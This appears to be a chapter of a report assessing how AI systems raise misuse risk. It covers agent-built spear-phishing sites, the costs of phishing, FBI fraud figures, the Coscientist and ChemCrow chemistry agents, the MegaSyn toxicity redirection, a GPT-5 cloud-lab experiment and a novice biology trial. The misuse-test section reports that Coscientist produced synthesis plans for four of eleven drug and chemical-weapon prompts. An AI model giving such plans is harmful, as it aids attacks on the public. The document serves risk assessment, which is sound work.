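### Websites built by coding agents

In 2023, METR's agent made an unconvincing copy of a login page. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested how far agents had advanced at this task. They gave 40 coding agents, built on models from eight companies, a picture of a website to copy. Each agent received five versions of the request, for 200 attempts in total.

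The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the site ran without errors on their machine. They compared a screenshot with the original pixel by pixel and scored similarity on a relative scale, from zero for the least similar copy in the test to 100% for the closest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on all five attempts and scored 92% for similarity, with about 11 minutes of processing. GPT-4o, the model that did the research in the 2024 trial, succeeded on two of five and scored 27%. GPT-5-Codex made the closest copies, but only two of its five sites ran. None of the sites from Meta's Llama or Amazon's Nova models ran.

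An agent's frequency of tool use predicted both measures better than its cost or output length. Some unsuccessful models wrote code into the chat instead of creating files, or explained how to build the site without building it. Many of their programs needed only small corrections. These models seem to have lacked agent skills more than knowledge of web programming, which suggests that training for tool use explains much of the difference in results. The researchers' programming tool may also have favoured some models, because most of the successful ones were already built into it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 failed because they refused, so their scores reflect willingness rather than ability.

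These results show progress on building the page but not on putting it online, the step where METR's agent finally got stuck. The sites ran only locally, and the researchers did not test whether they would deceive anyone. A pixel comparison can also miss a small mistake that a regular user of the real site would notice.

### The cost of a message and the value of a target

Let p be the chance that a target clicks, q the chance that a click leads to money, m the amount the attacker then gains, and c the cost of one message. Attacking a target is profitable on average when

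p × q × m > c

Heiding and colleagues used the click rates from their trial for p and an industry estimate of $136 for m. They had no reliable figure for q, so they used low, middle and high values of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%, taken from the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. Each automated email cost four cents for the AI models and one cent for email domains, and took a minute of the attacker's time. They assumed an expert would take 30 minutes to research and write an email.

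If the attacker's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage used in the model, an automated email costs 14 cents and earns $1.72 at the middle value of q. An expert's email earns almost the same but costs $2.75, so the advantage of automation in this model comes from lower labour costs rather than better persuasion.

Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. A target is worth the effort only if a successful attack brings in at least c / (p × q). On the same figures, that minimum is $215 if an expert writes the email, but only about $11 if the system does. Phishing Tackle explains that, because of the cost, attackers had largely reserved targeted messages for people such as finance directors and system administrators, and sent everyone else generic ones. Automation makes it worthwhile to research people with little money or influence.

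An attacker first has to build the system. Heiding and colleagues estimated 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, or $16,120. If F is this fixed cost, the number of targets needed to recover it is

N = F / (p × q × m − c)

This gives 2,859 targets at the high value of q, 10,213 at the middle value and 54,123 at the low value. Coding agents have probably reduced F since 2024, which would lower all three numbers.

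The result depends on the assumption that an expert spends half an hour on every email, but in the trial the whole group received the same expert-written text. So for a small group of similar people, an expert could be nearly as cheap as the system. The result also depends on a click rate of 54%. At the 4.5% click rate per email in the trial with older people, an automated message would earn about 14 cents, roughly what it costs.

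The largest uncertainty is q. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns by Oest and colleagues, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. That is close to the high value of q, so the middle value may be too low. However, Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

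### AI in reported fraud

Crime statistics now include some evidence that criminals use AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and is the first of these annual reports to include AI-assisted crime, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. More than 22,000 of about a million complaints mentioned AI, and those complaints involved losses of $893 million. The table compares the AI-linked losses that iTnews gives with total losses from an IC3 brochure and from Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

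| Type of crime in 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | over $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | about $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The category closest to the phishing in the trials is business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to obtain payments. This category has the smallest AI-linked share in the table, and even that share includes cases in which criminals cloned someone's voice.

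The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote an email, and a well-written one gives them little reason for suspicion. The $893 million is therefore best read as a minimum for losses in which AI played some part. The losses that AI caused could be lower, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without it.

The overall trend in reported losses does not settle the matter. Losses rose by 26% in 2025, from $16.6 billion the year before. They doubled over three years, but Keith Custer, an FBI agent quoted in WMAR's *You’re on a hit list*, said that some of the increase may reflect new reporting. Even if the whole rise was real, it could have other causes.

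AI developers have better evidence of malicious use, but not of losses. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and that Anthropic described its own measures against misuse. Such reports cover only operations that a company detected on its own service, and some don't involve fraud. Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, for example, involved breaking into computers. Heiding and Lermen also worked with Reuters journalists, who documented how scam compounds in Southeast Asia forced abducted people to use language models on victims. This confirms that organised criminals use AI in fraud, but doesn't show how much more they earn from it.

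### Delivery, account security and moving money

A reader commented under *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a summary of the 2024 trial, that if automated phishing is so cheap and effective, criminals should already be using it everywhere. The reply was that it was only a matter of time. A sceptic could answer instead that attackers have always been limited by having to get past email filters, break into an account and move the money before a bank stops the payment, rather than by writing the emails.

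Email filters limit what an attacker can earn. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934 others, about 5% as many, got through and led to incidents. If only 5% of the automated emails arrived, each one sent would earn about 9 cents on the middle estimate, less than the 14 cents it costs. The attacker breaks even when about 8% arrive. Messages written separately for each person may get through more often than usual, because many filters work by matching text from earlier messages.

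Defenders can use language models too. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge emails, it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing messages and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show how often it would flag legitimate email in practice. The university delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days, so wrongly blocking one in a thousand would have held up 30,000.

Account security limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password, but the first account is the hardest to get. That account gives the attacker an internal address, and in the university study, requests that seemed to come from a supervisor at such an address had the highest click rates. In a real incident there, attackers used seven accounts to try to divert payments overseas, and the university estimated that dealing with it cost $73,500. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the 2026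 trial, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage in advance.

Banks and police can still intervene after someone has been deceived. An 85-year-old retired physician in the trial with older people had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because his bank declined the transaction. Custer estimates that the FBI prevented more than $200 million in losses in 2025 by contacting people while scammers were still deceiving them. Better-written messages do not directly help criminals get around these interventions.

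The sceptical argument is weakest for investment fraud, the costliest category. Victims send the money themselves, often after long conversations with someone they have come to trust. In 2025, Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of it with forced labour. These groups need many people to talk to victims, so a model that could hold those conversations would remove one of their main constraints. The trials tested single emails and measured clicks, so they provide little evidence about the kind of fraud where automation could matter most.

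## GPT-4 connected to a chemistry robot

Davidson and colleagues' example of a narrow gain is Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used to let GPT-4 plan chemical experiments and run them on a laboratory robot. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) described an early version. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, December 2023) gave a fuller account in *Nature*.

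### The parts of Coscientist

The system's central component is the Planner, a copy of GPT-4 that receives a request in plain English, such as to perform a certain reaction. It can issue four commands: search the web, run a calculation, consult the hardware manuals or start an experiment. As with METR's agents, a program carries out each command and returns the result. The Planner's instructions are to search for information and calculate all the quantities before starting a reaction. They include a warning that understanding a task takes at least ten steps on average.

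A second language model does the web searches. It turns the Planner's question into search terms, reads pages from the first ten results and writes an answer. In the preprint, the researchers used GPT-3.5 for this because it was faster and seemed to do the job equally well. In their later tests, GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, mainly because it did not follow instructions for formatting its answers.

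The manual search gives the Planner technical details that GPT-4 never learned. An OpenAI model converts each of the 14 sections of the robot's manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner sends a query, the program converts it too, finds the sections with the closest embeddings and passes their text to the Planner.

Another part runs the Planner's calculations in an isolated environment, so a faulty program can't damage the computer. If the code fails, the Planner receives the error message and can correct the code and try again.

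The last part is the link to the robot, an Opentrons liquid handler that moves measured amounts of liquid between the wells of small plastic plates. Ordinary Python programs control it, so a model that can write Python can operate it once it has the right commands. Coscientist can also write out a procedure for a person to follow, or send its code to a cloud laboratory, where machines run experiments for remote customers. Emerald Cloud Lab, which employs one of the Nature authors, has its own programming language, which was new to GPT-4. Given the documentation, GPT-4 wrote code that ran successfully there on a caffeine sample. The instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, which the researchers took as a sign that cloud laboratories need automatic quality checks.

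### Two standard reactions

The researchers began with simple exercises. When asked to colour every other row of a plate, Coscientist wrote a program that did so. In a harder exercise, it had to find out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid by measuring how the liquids absorbed light. It succeeded only after the researchers prompted it to think about how colours absorb light.

The main demonstration used the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules using a palladium catalyst. The researchers supplied one plate of ready-made solutions, including several possible ingredients, two catalysts and two bases. A second plate sat on a module that could heat and shake it. Opentrons released this module after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned about it in pre-training.

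Coscientist searched the web for both reactions and their usual conditions. About half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. It then chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because a command for the heating module contained a wrong name. Coscientist looked up the module in the manual and corrected the program, which then ran.

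The researchers analysed the two mixtures with an instrument that separates a sample's substances and measures the masses of their molecules and fragments. The results matched the expected product of each reaction. This shows that the products formed, but not how much formed or how pure they were. The agent's choice of ingredients varied when the researchers repeated the task, but it never picked one unsuitable for the reaction.

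People still moved the plates by hand. They had also chosen the reactions and prepared the solutions, so Coscientist chose from a short list of chemicals and did not have to obtain any. The researchers report that no human took part in the decisions within those limits. Such preparation is still common. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review, describes most catalyst work with language models as proofs of concept that rely on selected tools and substantial human oversight.

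### Where the new ability came from

Nobody changed GPT-4's parameters. The ability to carry out a reaction came from the robot, the software connecting it to the model, and the documentation explaining how to use it. Of the three meanings of "created by post-training", this one most clearly involves a new ability, because no prompt could have made GPT-4 carry out a reaction on its own.

The evidence on chemical knowledge is more mixed. Boiko and colleagues asked several models how to make seven common compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol, and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure. Only GPT-4 with web search passed on ibuprofen, and it earned full marks on four other compounds in every trial. On the remaining two, it did worse than some models without search, possibly because these compounds are so common that the models already knew them well. Search therefore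 supplied knowledge that GPT-4 lacked but added little where pre-training had been enough. The researchers admit that their scoring was subjective.

Much of the rest was general ability that GPT-4 already had. To find out whether the model could learn from results, Boiko and colleagues turned the search for good reaction conditions into a game. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model chose a combination of conditions and learned the yield, which the researchers looked up in a published dataset. If y is the yield in one round, ȳ the average across all combinations and y_max the best one, the score for the round is

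(y − ȳ) / (y_max − ȳ)

A score of 1 means the best possible yield, and 0 is the average score for random choices. GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds and were higher than those of Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. GPT-4 may have seen the datasets in pre-training, although the researchers thought its first guesses would have been better if it had. GPT-3.5 produced very few usable results, mostly because it could not follow the required answer format.

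The laboratory connection was narrow, but it was useful only because GPT-4 already had the general abilities to plan, write code and correct its mistakes. A weaker model with the same tools would have gained much less, as the failure of GPT-3.5 suggests.

Adding tools also takes far fewer resources than teaching a model chemistry. *From Generalist to Specialist* (Han, Wan and colleagues, 2024) surveys both approaches. ChemDFM, one of the models it covers, was trained further on 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million chemistry papers, while Coscientist needed a web search and a robot manual.

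### The misuse test

The April 2023 preprint includes a test of whether Coscientist would help with harmful requests. Boiko and colleagues gave it 11 prompts about controlled drugs and known chemical weapon agents.

| Response | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Gave a synthesis plan | 4 |
| Refused after a web search | 5 |
| Refused at once | 2 |

The researchers made none of the substances. They called the four plans alarming, and they had further doubts about how reliable the refusals were.

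Four out of 11 is 36%, but with so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The figure also combines illegal drugs with chemical weapons, which pose very different dangers.

The test measured willingness more than ability. It counted how often Coscientist produced a plan, but a plan can be wrong. In one of the researchers' harmless examples, a plan for making the sweetener aspartame led to a molecule that lacked one of aspartame's groups of atoms. The test also didn't compare Coscientist with a person using an ordinary search engine, so it can't measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other resources available. Since the agent searched the public web, it might have done little more than save time for someone with training in chemistry.

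Even a correct plan is not a product. Suppose that an attacker must succeed at three steps: getting a sound plan, obtaining the materials and carrying out the work. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

P = p(plan) × p(materials) × p(work)

With invented values of 20%, 5% and 20%, P is 0.2%. If an AI system raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, P rises fourfold but is still only 0.8%. If the attacker already had an 80% chance of finding a sound plan, perfect advice would raise P only from 0.8% to 1%. The value of the plan therefore depends on how hard it was to get one before. In this example, P stays low even with a perfect plan because the materials are the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success.

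Some historical evidence supports treating materials as the bottleneck. In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that controls on ingredients, more than a lack of knowledge, have kept lone attackers from making nerve agents. They have instead turned to crude natural toxins, and police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin. Jogalekar worries that AI could weaken this barrier too, and thinks it makes nerve agent attacks slightly but significantly more likely. The Coscientist test provides no evidence about that worry, because the agent never had to obtain anything.

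Coscientist's successful experiments are good evidence that a language model can operate laboratory equipment and recover from a programming error. They provide little evidence that it could guide an untrained person through dangerous work outside a proper laboratory, because they involved harmless reactions on small plates, with ingredients that experts had selected and prepared.

### Safeguards and ChemCrow

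Whether Coscientist refused a request depended on the language model's responses. ChemCrow, a separate project from the same period, also had fixed checks built into its software. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including web search, software that predicts reactions and a remotely operated robot at IBM. ChemCrow used these to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the robot's software rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the software accepted it.

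Before ChemCrow plans or makes a molecule, a program compares it with international lists of chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them, and the run stops if there is a match. Another check looks for explosives, and the system asks the user for permission before it starts the robot. These checks should prevent accidents and casual misuse of ChemCrow itself. They don't protect against people who build their own agent, because those people would decide which checks to include.

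Secrecy has a similar weakness. Boiko and colleagues withheld Coscientist's full code and prompts until the United States had regulations for AI in science, but they released a simpler version and acknowledged that others could reproduce the results with publicly available agent software. They had more confidence in controls at the laboratory, and considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that anyone could connect to a model.

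Bran and colleagues also say that a person with access to the same tools could use them one by one, "with likely the same result". This limits how much danger to attribute to the language model. The tools handled the chemistry, while GPT-4 chose among them and passed information from one to the next. Such a system would mostly save an expert time, so someone who could not have used the tools alone would gain more from it.

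Such a person might also find it hard to tell good advice from bad. Four expert evaluators compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. When Bran and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers, it rated GPT-4's higher because they were more fluent and looked more complete, although they contained errors. A user without training in chemistry could easily make the same mistake. Such confident errors would make a novice less likely to succeed in a harmful project, and better tools would remove some of these errors.

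### MegaSyn

The year before Coscientist, another study showed how a small change could redirect a system that was narrow from the start. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, designs drugs with a program called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules. Other models predict how each molecule would act on the body. Normally, a molecule scores higher if it seems likely to act on the target of a disease and lower if it seems likely to be toxic.

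A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. In preparation, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed the scoring so that MegaSyn favoured toxicity. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapon agents, none of which had been in the training data. Many others were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could make them.

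Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Urbina as saying the work was no different from what the company had done before. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers removed details from the paper even after the team had censored itself. He also asks whether the work should have happened at all.

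The experiment is strong evidence that such a system is easy to redirect, but weak evidence about the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, makes this distinction and places the danger in the ease of redirection. The toxicity predictions are also less certain than the figure of 40,000 suggests. The new molecules differed markedly from the pesticides, pollutants and drugs in the toxicity model's training data, and such models tend to be least reliable on molecules unlike those they were trained on.

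Critics accepted that the change was easy but doubted that it brought anyone closer to a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that people in the field had long known that a model built to avoid toxicity could be made to seek it. He raised three main objections.

- Synthesis: a model that designs molecules can't reliably tell whether anyone could make them at a reasonable cost. Many promising drugs fail for this reason, and a weapon needs other physical properties besides toxicity.
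- Precursors: governments watch the chemicals needed for known agents. A molecule that needed none of them would interest an attacker, but von Csefalvay argued that current models did not help to find one.
- Known agents: existing chemical weapons are already lethal enough, so there is little reason to invent others. The standard antidotes to nerve agents should also work against new ones that act in the same way.

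Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* compares developing poisons with developing drugs. Drug developers struggle with unstable molecules, raw materials, manufacturing and regulation, which is partly why AI has not yet produced a wave of miracle drugs. The same obstacles would slow someone who wanted a new poison. The comparison is imperfect because a drug, unlike a poison, must also be safe and pass clinical trials.

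The objection about precursors is the least settled. Urbina and colleagues thought that synthesis-planning software might one day find routes that avoid watch-listed chemicals. Von Csefalvay's claim is about what the models of 2022 could do, so later models could overturn it. The objection about known agents has a more lasting basis, but it shifts the danger from design to synthesis. If attackers don't need new molecules, designing them was never the bottleneck, and help with making known ones matters more. That would make a system like Coscientist more relevant to the risk than one like MegaSyn, even though MegaSyn's output looked more frightening.

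### A changed goal and an added tool

MegaSyn and Coscientist both involved a narrow change, but the MegaSyn researchers changed the goal of a specialised system, while the Coscientist researchers gave a general model a specialised tool.

| | MegaSyn | Coscientist |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | drug-design program | general language model |
| What the researchers changed | the scoring of toxicity | access to search, manuals and a robot |
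| Effect | existing ability served a new goal | the model could run experiments |
| How a user directs it | by programming and interpreting chemical models | by making requests in plain English |
| Response to harmful requests | no means of refusing | refused 7 of 11 |
| Physical result | none | products of two harmless reactions |

MegaSyn could already tell toxic molecules from safe ones, because it had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. Testing it before the change would therefore have revealed most of its dangerous ability. Coscientist, however, could not act in a laboratory until the researchers connected the robot, so testing GPT-4 alone could not have measured that ability. To anticipate such a gain, evaluators have to consider what equipment people might connect to a model and test the two together.

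The two kinds of change also need different controls. A program like MegaSyn does not interpret requests, so it can't be trained to refuse them, and its developer can only restrict who has the software and the data used to build it. Urbina and colleagues proposed controlled online access for this reason. With a laboratory agent, the company that runs the model can refuse a request, the agent's builder can add checks like ChemCrow's, and a cloud laboratory can screen the experiment before it starts. Someone with an open-weight model and their own robot could avoid all three controls, but would still need the materials.

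MegaSyn and Coscientist benefit differently from general progress in AI. MegaSyn improves mainly with better chemical data and better predictions of toxicity. Coscientist's Planner is a general model, so replacing GPT-4 with a stronger one could improve its planning, code and error correction without any change to the robot. *AutoLabs* (2026) counts Coscientist among several agents that have moved towards laboratories able to design, run and interpret their own experiments. Such systems can become more capable as they adopt newer models, even if their laboratory equipment stays the same.

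## GPT-5 running experiments in a cloud laboratory

Customers send experiments to a cloud laboratory as code, robots and technicians carry them out, and the customers receive the data. One such laboratory ran a caffeine test for Coscientist. When a program also uses the data to choose the next experiment, researchers call the set-up a self-driving laboratory.

Coscientist completed two standard reactions on a robot that people loaded by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a far larger experiment, in which GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of mixtures for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives an overview, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work in detail.

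### How the loop worked

GPT-5's task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis. Scientists combine DNA that encodes a protein with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacterial cells), salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein without living cells. Researchers use the method to test new proteins quickly, but the ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The protein in this experiment glows green, and brighter mixtures have made more of it.

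Each round followed the same steps.

1. GPT-5 designed a set of plastic plates with 384 small wells each. A plate tested 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, alongside controls.
2. A program checked every design. It rejected any that called for unavailable ingredients, broke the volume limits or used the wrong layout. The researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because some always failed.
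3. Other software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow.
4. The laboratory sent the protein yields back to GPT-5.
5. GPT-5 analysed the yields, wrote a notebook entry with its explanations and new ideas, and designed the next plates.

GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, whereas Coscientist had to write and correct its own. Restricting GPT-5 to recipes helped keep mistakes rare. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design faults. On one, GPT-5 exceeded the total volume allowed in a well, and on the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well.

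### Six rounds

| Round | Plates | What was new for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | nothing: it relied on what it had learned in training |
| 2 | 32 | results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | some of the extra ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | internet access, a computer, data-analysis software, the best published recipe, fuller measurements, better lysate and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | results from round 4 |
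| 6 | 128 | experts' criteria for choosing among its designs |

The six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI reports larger figures, over 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which match the total Smith and colleagues give for the whole project.

Cost and yield both improved sharply in round 4. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from internet access and a computer, which are post-training enhancements, because GPT-5 received them at the same time as the published recipe and the better lysate and DNA.

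In its early notebook entries, written without the published recipe, GPT-5 identified one group of ingredients as a major cost and suggested cheaper substitutes. Several of these substitutes had also been important in the published recipe. GPT-5 had therefore learned useful biochemistry in training, and the laboratory let it test that knowledge.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff reformulated several ingredients after GPT-5's notebook recorded that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields. The typical variation between copies then fell to 17%. The staff also bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and improved the lysate.

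### The size of the gain

The measure of success was the cost of a gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues (2025), cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies a cost of about $1,280 per litre. The 40% saving per gram came from a mixture about 23% cheaper and a yield 27% higher.

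Most of the reduction in the mixture's cost came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the published recipe's cost. The new recipes contained a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA, but the robots added the same amounts of both to every well, so GPT-5 did not choose these reductions. At the published ingredient prices, its changes to the rest of the mixture account for only about $65 of the $390 saved per litre. GPT-5's main contribution was finding mixtures that made more protein from less lysate and DNA, though Ginkgo's improved lysate probably helped too.

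The comparison has other weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's results from the published paper instead of testing it with their own lysate, so differences between laboratories could explain part of the gain. The main figures also come from small tubes that staff prepared by hand. In the robots' plates, where mixtures get less oxygen, the cheapest recipe made only slightly more protein than the published one (0.29 grams a litre compared with about 0.25). Another of GPT-5's recipes made 0.72 grams a litre in the plates, although its results varied widely.

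The researchers optimised the mixtures for a single harmless, well-studied protein. When they tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. They also compared GPT-5 with a recipe, not with another method of choosing experiments, so an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots might have done as well.

The paper is a company preprint, and all of its authors work for OpenAI or Ginkgo. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would make it much more credible.

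### Language models, chemists and optimisers

At the University of Liverpool, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared a language model with human experts at finding a mixture that produces as much hydrogen as possible under light (*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*). The model directed the first 23 batches of robot experiments. A team of chemists then continued from those results, and the model continued separately in two independent runs. Each had a budget of 160 experiments, according to the summary of the study in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

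The researchers then made the best mixture from each search 15 times.

| Search | Hydrogen produced (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, one run | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, another run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists clearly beat the weaker run, but their small lead over the stronger one could be due to chance. They also started from results the model had produced, and they spent about 35 person-hours on reasoning, while the model needed about one hour.

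The model's mistakes show its limits more clearly than its final scores do. It treated a platinum compound as pure platinum, so its calculations of platinum content were wrong throughout. It submitted one batch twice. Late in one run, it lost track of its best recipe and returned to one that had worked best under earlier conditions. Yeow and colleagues attribute the later errors mostly to the model's limited context window and to failures of its data-analysis tool. METR's 2023 agents lost track of their work in similar ways. Chemists in Liverpool noticed the errors, but a user without training in chemistry might not have.

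Researchers also disagree about how much language models learn from experimental results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave open-source models tasks in genetics and chemistry and replaced the true results with shuffled ones. The models did no worse, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training. Standard statistical methods consistently beat the models.

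The Liverpool model did respond to results. When Yeow and colleagues restarted it 20 times without experimental data, it proposed what later became a leading four-ingredient combination in at most 2 of 320 suggestions. When they restarted it with data from 23 batches, it proposed the combination in 194 of 320. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the shuffled-results finding may not apply to newer models.

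Combining a language model with an optimiser may work better than using either alone. In *La Agente Óptima*, a language model sets up the search and intervenes when something goes wrong, while Bayesian optimisation handles the routine choice of experiments. On a chemistry robot, this system raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days, at a lower cost than a human-directed search. On another robot, it found and corrected a measurement fault during the run. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* also reports that such combinations outperform optimisation alone, especially early in a search, when the model's background knowledge helps most.

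The review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) concludes that results like these should be attributed to the whole system unless researchers test its parts separately. The Ginkgo result therefore does not show what GPT-5 could do with other equipment.

Automated analysis of experiments can also be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a well-known automated laboratory that reported dozens of new materials. Later analysis found that many were forms of known materials, and a published correction withdrew the claims of novelty. The robots had worked, but the automated analysis was less careful than an expert's would have been. Even someone who only wanted to repeat known work would need to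 know whether it had succeeded.

### A trial with novices

Biologists often describe hands-on skill as tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily learn from written instructions. If AI models could teach this skill, or robots could replace it, an important obstacle to misuse would weaken.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could help people acquire such skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave them all four hours of training in using language models, and then randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

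The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers gave participants only the goal of each task, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

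Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6.

In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and the group with AI finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with AI.

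After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. A small benefit is therefore most likely for novices using mid-2025 AI models, and a very large one is unlikely. AI models have improved considerably since then.

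Some of the models' weaknesses were gaps in knowledge. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment in a way that text can't.

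### Whether robots replace hands-on skill

Hong and colleagues' trial and the Ginkgo experiment seem to point in opposite directions, but they tested different things.

| | Ginkgo experiment | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experiments | GPT-5 | novices, about half of them with AI help |
| Who worked out the methods | Ginkgo's staff | the novices |
| Who did the physical work | mostly robots | the novices |
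| Who caught practical problems | GPT-5 and experienced staff | the novices |
| What the researchers measured | cost and yield of one protein | tasks completed |

Every participant in the trial worked by hand, so the results don't show how a novice would do with robots. Automation would remove some of the difficulties, such as measuring small volumes accurately or keeping samples free of contamination. It would not have corrected the wrong DNA sequences, because a robot carries out whatever design it is given unless something in the system checks it.

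The Ginkgo experiment involved no novices. Specialists had built the workflow, prepared the lysate and fixed the ingredients that caused uneven results. This suggests that a customer of an automated laboratory might not need those hands-on skills, but the laboratory's operator still does.

With a cloud laboratory, someone with harmful intentions no longer needs the skill to do the work themselves, but they do need a laboratory that has suitable equipment and will accept the job. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that robots and sample handling have advanced more slowly than software and remain fairly rigid. A laboratory that runs one kind of experiment very well may be unable to run another without new protocols, and people wrote the protocols at Ginkgo.

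### Customer checks, screening and human review

Laboratory operators can intervene before an experiment starts, whether or not the AI model refused to help.

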